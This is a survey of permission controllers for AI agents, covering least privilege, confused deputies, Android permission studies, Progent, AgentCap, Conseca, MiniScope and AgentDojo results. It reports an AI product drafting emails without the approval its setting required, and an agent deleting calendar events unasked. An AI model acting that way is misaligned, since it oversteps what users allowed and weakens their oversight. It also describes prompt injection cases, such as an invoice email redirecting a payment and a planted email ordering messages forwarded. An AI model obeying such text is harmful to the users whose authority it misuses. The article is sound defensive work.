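# Permission controllers for AI agents

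## What a permission controller does

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending email, querying a database or moving money. A permission controller is software outside the model that limits those actions. It decides what the agent may do for a given task, checks each action against those limits before it runs, blocks some actions, and holds others until someone approves them. Operating systems have long done much the same for ordinary programs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, from ordinary language, and much of what it reads comes from people other than its user.

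### From a request to a tool call

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools and their descriptions. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with given arguments, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces output without a tool call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the call as the natural place for a security decision, because it is where a plan in text begins to affect something outside the model. They include reads as well as writes, so looking up a private record needs authorisation just as deleting it does, though the consequences differ.

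Suppose a user gives an agent access to mail, files, calendar and payments, and tells it to find Acme's March invoice and pay it if it matches the purchase order for £1,840. The agent might search the mail for Acme, open a message, read the attached invoice, search the files for the purchase order, compare the totals, and call the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. The user specified none of these calls. The agent chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, and on another run it might start in an accounts folder and never open the mail. The first reason agents are hard to authorise, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), is that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority.

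Each call to an outside service carries a credential, such as a login session or an API key (a secret string by which the service recognises a program). The credential establishes who is acting (authentication), but not whether the task justifies the act (authorisation). Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. The payment service would receive the same key with a transfer of £1,840 to Acme as with a transfer of £18,400 to a stranger, and would find it valid for both, because the key doesn't record that the user asked for one invoice to be paid. *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design by Silverlock at the network company Cloudflare, adds that companies built service credentials for long-lived software, often giving them broad access and replacing them rarely, so a key given to an agent stays valid after a task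 that took minutes has ended.

### Permission, authority, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission is a policy entry that allows one kind of operation on given resources, sometimes under conditions, such as "read messages from Acme". Authority is everything the agent can read or change with the permissions it holds. A few permissions can give an agent a great deal of authority. For example, a single unconditional permission to send email lets the agent contact anyone with an email address.

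A grant is the set of permissions that an agent receives for a task. An approval is an explicit decision, by a person or a designated reviewer, that lets a particular action run or enlarges the grant. The presence of a tool in the harness shows only that the agent can call it, and is neither a grant nor an approval. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read an invoice needs separate permission to forward it.

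A grant is sufficient if the agent can complete the task with it. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant gives strictly less authority. Over-privilege is holding or using more authority than the task needs. In the invoice task, access to the calendar is a clear example. Access to the whole mailbox is a less obvious example, because the agent needs some of the mail and does not know in advance which messages.

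### Guards, deputies and the split between deciding and enforcing

Permission controllers rely on old principles, though some of the vocabulary is new. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks whether the person asking has a right to enter. They offered eight design principles for the guard, and two of them underlie nearly everything written about permissions for agents. Least privilege requires that every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from malice. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so they were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority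 behind it may have changed since.

Two more of the eight principles matter for controllers. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of allowed actions tends to block something, which somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed because it tends to let something through. The other principle, psychological acceptability, concerns users. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they must translate their mental picture of what needs protecting into a very different specification language.

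Their guard both decides and enforces, but designs for agents usually separate the two jobs. In Silverlock's architecture, an access engine decides whether this agent may perform this action for this task, and the harness and the network layer enforce the decision. The harness has access to the tool and its arguments, so it can distinguish a read from an update. The network layer usually has access only to the traffic's destination, but it can stop a connection that never passed through the harness. Instructions in the prompt, such as a ban on transfers to strangers, may influence what the model does, but they don't enforce the decision because other text can lead the model to ignore them.

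Separating the decision from its enforcement creates a weakness, because the decision can lose detail before it is enforced. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to a colleague, Alice. The system records the policy correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and cannot check whether the agent is sending that summary or sending it to Alice.

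A still older failure shows why checking whether the agent has permission is not enough. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had a licence to write in its own directory so that it could update a statistics file. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had applied its rules correctly, since the compiler had a licence to write there. Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it had both its own authority and its user's, and could not specify which one it meant to use. He proposed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied.

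An agent is in the compiler's position because it holds the user's authority to pay and reads text that other people wrote. If the message from Acme contains a line asking for payment to a new account, the agent may follow it as if the user had written it. This is prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues class as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in outside content. A check on only whether the agent may make payments will pass, just as the operating system's check did. The controller needs to compare the payee with a source that the sender cannot write to, such as the company's own supplier records. Zhou and Zhang state the general rule that a document can supply facts that help the agent choose within its grant, but only an authorised source can widen the grant.

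### What phones showed about asking people

Asking the user about everything could avoid much of this. Permission requests on mobile phones have reached a very large number of people. Early versions of Android displayed a list of permissions when a user installed an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or give up the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know that the permissions existed, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. The system was still of some use, since a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a particular time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

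Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, then looked at what apps did with the access they had obtained. They gave 36 people modified phones that logged each use of a protected resource for a week, then showed them examples and asked what they would have allowed. At least 80% would have blocked something, and participants overall wanted to block over a third of the requests, even though install-time permissions already covered these uses.

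Later versions of Android instead asked users at run time, when an app wanted the resource. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests (*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*). This does not prove that they granted too much, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Wijesekera and colleagues raised the risk that frequent prompts cause careless approval, but their week of logging did not test it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites studies of privacy fatigue and security warnings to support the stronger claim that people often over-grant when prompts overwhelm them.

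Agents make the problem worse because they can generate many more requests. An Android app of that period requested about four permissions, once, at installation. The invoice task involves five or six tool calls, and the user may set a dozen such tasks in a day. The Android researchers' remedy was to ask users less often. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Felt's group concluded that the system could grant most permissions automatically and should ask at run time for 16% of them.

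### The controller's cycle

A full controller has seven steps: it infers a grant, contracts it, checks each call, holds some calls, obtains approval, executes, and lets the grant expire. The invoice example illustrates each step.

The controller starts with permission inference, working out from the request and its setting which permissions the task needs, such as reading mail, reading files and making a payment. MiniScope, for example, computes a smallest set of privileges for the calls in a proposed plan. In Silverlock's design, a person does much of this work beforehand by writing a template for each kind of task. At the start of a run, the engine cuts the template down to what the initiating user and the agent service may themselves do. First guesses tend to be too broad. Somebody might include calendar access in case the agent needs to check a due date. This would be a speculative permission,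 one included because the agent might need it and without evidence that the task does.

Permission contraction removes or narrows whatever the task does not need. For the invoice, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Broad grant | After contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send and delete all messages | Read messages from Acme dated March or April |
| Files | Read and edit all files | Read the purchase-order folder |
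| Calendar | Read all entries | None |
| Payments | Pay anyone any amount | Make one payment of £1,840 to Acme's account on record |

Contraction can make a grant too narrow. If Acme bills through an accounting service that has its own address, the mail rule hides the invoice and the grant is no longer sufficient. The controller will then refuse an action that the task needed and the user would have allowed. Users may switch off a controller that produces many of these false denials.

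Once the agent starts, the harness passes every call to the controller, which compares the operation, arguments and target with the grant. The controller blocks a transfer of £18,400 at this point, without human review. Silverlock adds that the software must finalize the complete request before the check and then execute that same request. Otherwise, the software may execute a different request from the one the controller approved.

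Some calls fall within the grant but should still wait. The controller turns such a call into a held action, stopping it before it takes effect. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a 2026 set of lecture slides, bases the default on how much an action matters and whether it can be undone. Reading a repository and making reversible local edits are automatic. Sending an email, publishing a grade or deploying software requires a person to approve that exact action. Deleting data requires approval from two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards. A payment should require at least the same approval as an email.

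The reviewer then sees the payee, account and amount next to the invoice and purchase order, and approves or rejects the payment. Approval covers that payment and no other business with Acme. The reviewer can also expand the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it read messages from the accounting service. Progent, a system of programmable rules, requires approval for any such expansion.

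The harness then executes the payment and records what happened. Even with a valid credential, the payment service may time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the money has gone. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second attempt may then repeat a purchase that the user authorised only once. Finally, the grant and its credential expire when the task ends. Otherwise, the agent could still use the permission to pay during the next task, including when prompted to by text it reads.

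### Who should decide

The field has not settled who or what makes the decisions in this cycle. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions, rather than having a vendor fix one policy for everyone. They classified each proposal by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that statement into an internal policy, and how it enforces the result. Six proposals have users write their wishes in ordinary language. Five need no user input and have a model predict the policy from the request or its context. Others offer a fixed menu like a phone's, labels for private and public data, or a rule language, and one lets the user write arbitrary code. Twelve enforce the policy deterministically at run time, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. Only three have the user decide whether actions comply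 as the agent works.

Three aims recur across these proposals: little effort for the user, a formally grounded policy, and deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, but they list one, FORGE, under each aim, so the gap may be narrower than they suggest. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

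The commercial products looked different. In late May and early June 2026, the two researchers examined the permission settings of Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex, then gave each agent tasks to test whether the settings worked. All except ChatGPT's agent mode relied on asking the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

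The researchers expected Claude's "Needs approval" setting to prompt the user every time, but on at least three occasions Claude created an email draft without a prompt, apparently because a model had reviewed the action and judged that the user's request implied consent. They reported this to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, a session kept its access to a folder once it was granted, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Codex was more transparent. Its model reviewer was off by default and had a visible switch, although the switch applied to every tool in the session at once. All five products are closed, so the researchers could only observe them from the outside, and the versions they tested may have changed since. Their observations suggest that users who wanted fewer prompts mostly had to let a model decide for them, with little control over how it decided.

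Five approaches are in use for controlling what an agent may do. Ordinary code can check every call against rules that people wrote in advance. Software can infer permissions from the task and grant them separately for each request. The user can approve or reject each action held for review. A second model can review the agent's proposed actions in the user's place. Or the designer can let the agent act without asking inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or network limits what any program can reach.

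## Rules written in advance and checked in code

Text that misleads an agent about what to do can also mislead it about its permissions, so a model that controls its own access is likely to fail just when control is needed. This is the main argument for having ordinary code decide instead, by checking each tool call against an explicit policy.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AGENTCAP* that agents usually merge two decisions that other secure systems keep separate, choosing an action and authorising it. They would treat every call from the model as an untrusted request. The authorising code checks the tool name and arguments without interpreting the email or invoice that prompted the call. It gives the same answer to identical calls and refuses any call that no rule allows. This default denial applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle at the boundary between the agent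 and its tools.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested three detectors for injected instructions, which raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. A rule about payments does not have to recognise an attack, because a transfer to a stranger breaks the rule whether the cause was an injection, a misread invoice or a bad guess. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives an example without an attacker, in which a user asks for room in the calendar for a meeting and the agent deletes other events to make space.

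The argument's proponents accept that code of this kind can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot check whether the agent uses them correctly. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards one of several acceptable products.

### How Progent checks a call

Progent puts a module between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, measure the length of a list or match a text pattern. In a slightly simplified form of the notation, a rule for the invoice payment might be:

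```
allow send_payment when {
  payee = "Acme Ltd" and account = "40118273" and amount = 1840
}
```

When the agent calls `send_payment`, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the ones that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call. The payment to Acme's account therefore goes through. Progent blocks three other calls that whoever wrote the policy did not have to foresee: a transfer of £18,400, a transfer of £1,840 to a different account, and an attempt to email the invoice to a third party, which fails because the policy has no rule for email.

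Progent can respond to a violation by stopping the agent, asking the user what to do next, or returning an error message in place of the tool's result. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default. It gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's original task, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction can drop it and continue the task.

An organisation can also set permanent rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these before the rules for the current task, and a task rule cannot allow a call that a permanent rule forbids. For example, a company could ban transfers above £10,000, and the ban would hold even if a later task rule about Acme allowed a larger one.

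The invoice rule checks only the arguments of the current call, so it would not stop the agent from repeating the payment after a timeout. Whoever writes the rule also needs to know Acme's account number before the task starts.

### Changing the policy during a task

Writing a new rule by hand for every invoice is impractical, so Progent has a model draft the policy from the user's request. When the model drafts the policy, it has read only the request and the list of tools, both of which Shi and colleagues assume are trustworthy. But many tasks depend on information the agent learns later.

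In one example, a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs to read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. The drafting model proposes adding these permissions. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes a tighter rule that allows messages only to that account. One of the emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. This instruction may lead the drafting model to propose permission to send email as well.

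The legitimate additions and the malicious one both come from text that the agent read, and Progent does not rely on a model to distinguish them. As a precaution, Progent withholds the result of the latest call while the model decides whether that call could justify a new policy. If the model decides that it could, it then sees the result and drafts the policy. A solver checks whether the draft expands the agent's permissions.

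Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Anything else is an enlargement. Progent can't compare the two sets by listing their members, since an amount or a message body can take too many values. It converts the policies into logical formulas instead. For a tool with arguments *v*, the formula Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) is true when no forbidding rule matches *v* and at least one allowing rule does. The new policy is a narrowing if, for every tool and every *v*,

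Φ<sub>*P*′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*).

Progent passes this condition to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any variable values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Suppose a draft changes the invoice rule from exactly £1,840 to any amount up to £2,000. A payment of £1,900 satisfies the new formula but not the old one, so the draft is an enlargement. Replacing Acme's account with a different one is also an enlargement, even though the new policy allows no more calls than before.

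Progent immediately applies updates that narrow the policy, but updates that widen it need approval. That approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts all such updates, refuses them all, or decides tool by tool. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, whatever the drafting model has read, a property they call monotonic confinement. Only 6% of updates in their main tests widened the policy, which suggests that a human approver would not face many requests. The proof does not protect users who approve the wrong update, or whose request was so vague that the initial policy was too broad.

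### Permissions on resources, and tokens for calls

Progent attaches each rule to a tool, so an agent that can reach the same calendar through three tools needs three rules, and a fourth if a developer adds another tool that reaches it. AC4A attaches permissions to the calendar itself. An application's developers arrange its contents as a tree, for example years that contain months that contain days, and each permission pairs a place in the tree with an action such as read, write or create. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day of that month, whether the agent calls the calendar's tools or opens the calendar in a browser.

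For each call, the application supplies a function that works out the necessary permissions from the tool's name and arguments. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and lets the call run only if nothing remains. For example, an agent with permission to read the June calendar might request events from 20 June to 10 July. Permission to read the July dates would be missing, so AC4A would refuse the call and show the user the missing permission. In a browser, AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on the travel site Expedia with an agent that had permission to read flight listings. The agent could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission to create a booking for that flight.

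AC4A's default denial does not cover web page elements that its configuration file leaves out. These stay visible because most headings and menus need no protection. Forgetting an entry exposes information without blocking anything, which is the type of mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to overlook. AC4A would also be less suited than Progent to the invoice payment. Sharma and Grossman concede that it cannot easily express limits on amounts, and that a checkout below $200 would need its own place in the tree.

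Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap applies its rules to calls and fills both gaps in the invoice rule. A policy engine checks each call and, if it passes, issues a capability token, which is a signed record of the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, with an expiry time and a number of uses. A gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs. Hardy proposed the same idea for the Tymshare compiler, and AgentCap adds the limits on time and uses.

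The sample rule for sending money permits one call within 30 seconds. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and must declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment. The model makes that declaration itself, so it is poor evidence of what the agent is doing. Requiring the declaration does, however, prevent the agent from using a token meant for one purpose for another.

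The rule also restricts where the recipient's details may come from. The policy writer labels the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text such as messages as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that arrive from each source and refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. In the invoice task, the user typed Acme's name but no account number, so AgentCap would accept the number on the invoice only if the agent had also found it in a trusted field, such as one in the supplier records. The sample rule protects only the recipient, so an altered amount would pass unless the policy writer protected the amount too.

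AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, and the default settings look harsh for the sample rule. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies its score by 0.7. The rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so one refusal would stop the agent from making payments. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could pay anyone again.

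### Attack success and task completion on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that researchers have used to compare several of these systems. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it paired each task with every goal from the same setting to produce 629 attack cases. In the bank setting, for example, one user task is to pay a bill that the agent finds in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

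The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark reports task completion with and without an attack, as well as attack success, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

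| System | Agent model | Who wrote the policy | Attack success, before and after | Completion under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with hand-written permissions for harmless read-only tools | 39.9% to 1.0% | 73.61% to 59.64%, in a later test by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | Its developers | 45.63% to 5.09% | 73.61% to 74.88% |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | Its developers | 33.23% to 0% | 75.68% to 75.04% |

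Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A through case studies and did not run it on AgentDojo. The case studies show that AC4A blocks anything its permissions do not grant, but they do not provide attack success or task completion rates to compare with those of the other systems.

The reductions in attack success are large, but the two systems' figures are not directly comparable. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks, reasoning that these only steer the agent to another legitimate hotel, and the two teams reported different baseline attack success rates for the same model. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao then ran both systems on the same 949 attack cases and found AgentCap better on both measures. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 78.35% of tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent. They attribute much of the difference to Progent's drafted policies, which often restricted an argument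 to values the model had listed in advance and so blocked legitimate calls. Shi and colleagues had reported that Progent maintained task completion in their own tests.

People wrote AgentCap's policies, while a model wrote Progent's. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, then froze them before the tests. They did not tailor the rules to individual attacks, but they knew which 97 tasks the agent would receive, and a company that deploys an assistant would not know its tasks in advance. Progent's model had to draft a policy for each task as it came. The comparison is therefore partly between careful human authors and a 2024 model. A rival team ran it once for each setting.

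Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's 1.0% attack success rate with every enlargement accepted automatically, to represent a careless user. The figure therefore does not measure the protection that the solver and the approver provide, since nothing the solver flagged was refused. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which brought attack success down to 2.5% without any updates. Attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and each enlargement, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would always reject an attacker's address.

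The rules make less difference with newer models, which resist more of these attacks unaided. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. Fixed attacks are a lenient test, however, and Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence can easily stop any particular attack without being robust. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that targeted the policy updates, which raised attack success only slightly.

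Neither attack success nor task completion measures how much unnecessary authority a policy leaves with the agent. A policy might allow payments to anyone and still score well if no attack in the benchmark uses them, so a low rate of attack success is weak evidence that a policy is tight. *Ajar* (2026) measures excess authority directly by testing each defence with calls that the task needs and calls that it does not. Of the five defences it tested on AgentDojo, two let through almost the same amount of excess authority, weighted by potential harm, yet their task completion without an attack differed by 37 percentage points. A policy that blocks more useful work therefore doesn't necessarily leave the agent with less unnecessary authority.

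### Writing rules and keeping them correct

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to write the rules and keep them correct as tools and tasks change. If a rule is mistaken, a deterministic check will still enforce it reliably.

The developers' experience supports the objection. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o sought only a misleading text answer, which a check on tool calls cannot catch. The others succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or a source of text unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also built a tool that looks for conflicts between rules. With it, they found that a customer-service policy with only eight capabilities never let any agent delete a customer's record, because one rule required something that another excluded. Their banking policy had a similar fault. Sharma and Grossman consider AC4A's most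 significant practical limitation to be the need to write and maintain the mappings from calls and page elements to resources. They mapped Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could make their mapping wrong.

One reply is that people can at least inspect written rules, and software can test a change before anyone relies on it. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) developed *Agenra*, a policy language for this purpose. Agenra checks an agent's calls while the agent works, as do Progent and AgentSpec, a customisable rule system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. Agenra also counts how often the agent has used each permission, which makes changes to a policy harder to judge.

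Widening a permission can make a valid workflow fail when permissions have limited uses. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists the permission for B first, and the controller counts each deletion against the first listed permission that covers it and has a use left. The agent can delete A and then B, because each deletion uses its own permission. If somebody widens the permission for B to cover either file, deleting A uses up the widened permission. The agent then can't delete B, because the only permission left is for A. The widened policy also permits the agent to delete A twice, which the old policy would have prevented.

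The same thing could happen with payments. If a policy allows one payment to a printing firm and, below that, one payment to Acme, extending the printer's permission to cover Acme too could let the agent pay Acme twice and never pay the printer.

A check on individual calls would miss the lost workflow, because the new policy still allows every individual deletion that the old one allowed at the start of the task. Running the workflow once might also miss it, since deleting B before A still works. Progent's solver cannot represent this failure because it compares sets of permitted calls and does not track how permissions are used from one call to the next.

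When more than one permission covers an action, the controller can't always know which one to use up. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues explain why by adapting a result from Barth and Mitchell, who studied digital licences in 2006. Suppose one permission can be used once, for either A or B, and another can be used once, for either A or C. The agent begins with A. If the controller uses up the first permission, the agent can no longer do B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can no longer do C. The controller must choose before it knows which of the two the agent will attempt next.

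Agenra therefore keeps the simple charging rule and checks each revision of the policy. It looks for a relation between the usage counts under the old policy and those under the new one. The relation must hold at the start, and after that, whenever the old policy could charge a call successfully, the new policy must be able to charge it too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before will then still work, however long it is. The widened deletion permission fails this test. Some revisions pass because of their structure, such as raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two permissions that never cover the same call. For others, a program generates a candidate relation and Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs, verifies it.

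The researchers tested the checker on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that kept the existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. These results do not establish how well the checker would handle the changes developers make in practice, though it did certify one real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised its agent's free allowance from five messages to ten. The method can reject a harmless revision, and its guarantees assume that the agent makes one call at a time and that the code around the checker translates the policy correctly.

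When the checker cannot certify a revision, Agenra can search through possible sequences of calls, but the search time rises steeply with the number of events. For a small task with six tools, a search of up to six events took less than a second, and one of up to eight took more than two and a half minutes.

Even a certified revision may enforce the wrong policy. In the researchers' main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report once. The original policy required the text to be public and the address to be Alice's, but it did not require the text to come from the step that removes the private parts, so the agent could send other public text instead. When the researchers replayed calls from their agent trials, this policy allowed five improper messages that a simpler, hand-coded guard rejected. After they added the missing rule, the policy rejected all five.

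Another test of Agenra raised the limit on sending from one message to two. The checker correctly certified the change because every workflow that had succeeded before would still succeed. The change also allowed the agent to send the report twice if a reviewer approved the second message. Agenra treats preserving old workflows and excluding harmful ones as separate questions. To exclude the duplicate report, it needs an author to have specified that Alice should receive the report only once.

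## Permissions inferred from the task

Rules written in advance have to cover every task an agent might receive, but the right rule often depends on the task. Deleting email makes sense when the user asks the agent to clear out junk, but not when the user asks for a summary. A fixed rule must allow deletion in both cases or forbid it in both. The alternative is to infer separate permissions for each task from the user's request.

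Organisations rarely set permissions by task for their staff. They give permissions to roles, so an accountant can open every supplier's records even on days when she needs none of them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this to the work of changing each person's access for every new assignment. An agent's task, by contrast, already arrives as text, which software can read in a fraction of a second. A misled agent, however capable, also cannot misuse a credential that the controller never issued.

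### Role grants and task grants compared

Noyan tested the idea on 600 synthetic requests to agents in six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might need cut that score by 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary permissions from the request increased the reduction to 84.4%. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

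The 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed, and a controller that granted nothing would score 100%. The model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of the test tasks, and the department limits raised this to 23%. Noyan had decided before the experiment that a controller fit for deployment should withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that worked from six examples, withheld necessary permissions from only 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones to 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

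A better model might not help much, because the list of permissions was too coarse. Permission to read a database covered both harmless and sensitive records, and this permission accounted for about a third of the remaining excess risk. Noyan also tried fixed rules as a backstop against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules removed nothing further when the model was in place. Without the model, they reduced the limits of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

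Every request in the test was legitimate, so the results do not show how the model would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the model would grant too many permissions if someone tampered with the task description.

### What the model decides and what code decides

Noyan's model picks permissions from a fixed list, whereas in Conseca a model writes a policy for the task before the agent starts. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and computes the least permissive set of permissions that covers it. PAuth authorises only the specific operations that the request implies, and MetaPermit applies fixed rules to a model's description of each call.

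| Design | What a model decides | What code decides | What untrusted text can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The policy for the task | Whether each call satisfies the policy | The agent's calls, but not the policy, unless the text gets into data that the developer trusts |
| MiniScope | The plan of calls | The cheapest permissions for the plan, and whether each call falls within what the user approved | The plan, and therefore the permissions that MiniScope asks the user to approve |
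| PAuth | How to translate the request into expected calls | Whether each call and its arguments match the translation | The agent's calls, and details that the agent looks up to complete a vague request |
| MetaPermit | The answers to five questions about each call | Whether those answers permit the call | The agent's calls and some of the answers |

### A policy from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian built Conseca at Google for an agent that handles files and email on a Linux machine (*Contextual Agent Security*, 2025). Conseca gives a separate model the user's request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context included the date, email addresses, and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files.

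For each operation, the model writes whether the agent may run it, a condition on its arguments and a reason in plain English. For a request to reply to any urgent work email, the policy let the agent send mail only as the user, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it blocked deletion. Ordinary code checks each command against the policy. If the code refuses a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else. Developers can have the user approve the policy before the agent starts.

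An instruction hidden in an email may mislead the agent, but it does not reach the model that writes the policy. This protection depends on how well the developer judges which context to trust. Giving the policy model more context allows a more precise policy, but Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address could in principle contain an instruction.

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 tasks five times each. The agent completed 14.0 on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca, about the same as the 12.2 it completed under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. They also planted an email that told the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every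 task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is weak evidence of security, and Tsai and Bagdasarian describe the results as preliminary.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that the policy-writing model is safe, and for checking actions one at a time, since a series of harmless-looking actions can do harm together. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge both problems, noting that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the task and that an agent can flood an inbox by sending emails that would each be harmless alone. Like Progent's rule for the invoice, a Conseca policy would not stop the agent from paying Acme twice.

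### The cheapest permissions for a plan

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) use a solver to choose permissions because, they argue, nothing guarantees that a model will follow an instruction to keep them to a minimum. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call. OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account with another. Services already publish their scopes, each of which permits a group of operations, such as all those that read a calendar.

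Several scopes often allow the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar, so MiniScope has to choose between them. It weights each scope by the number of operations the scope allows, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that still allows every call in the plan.

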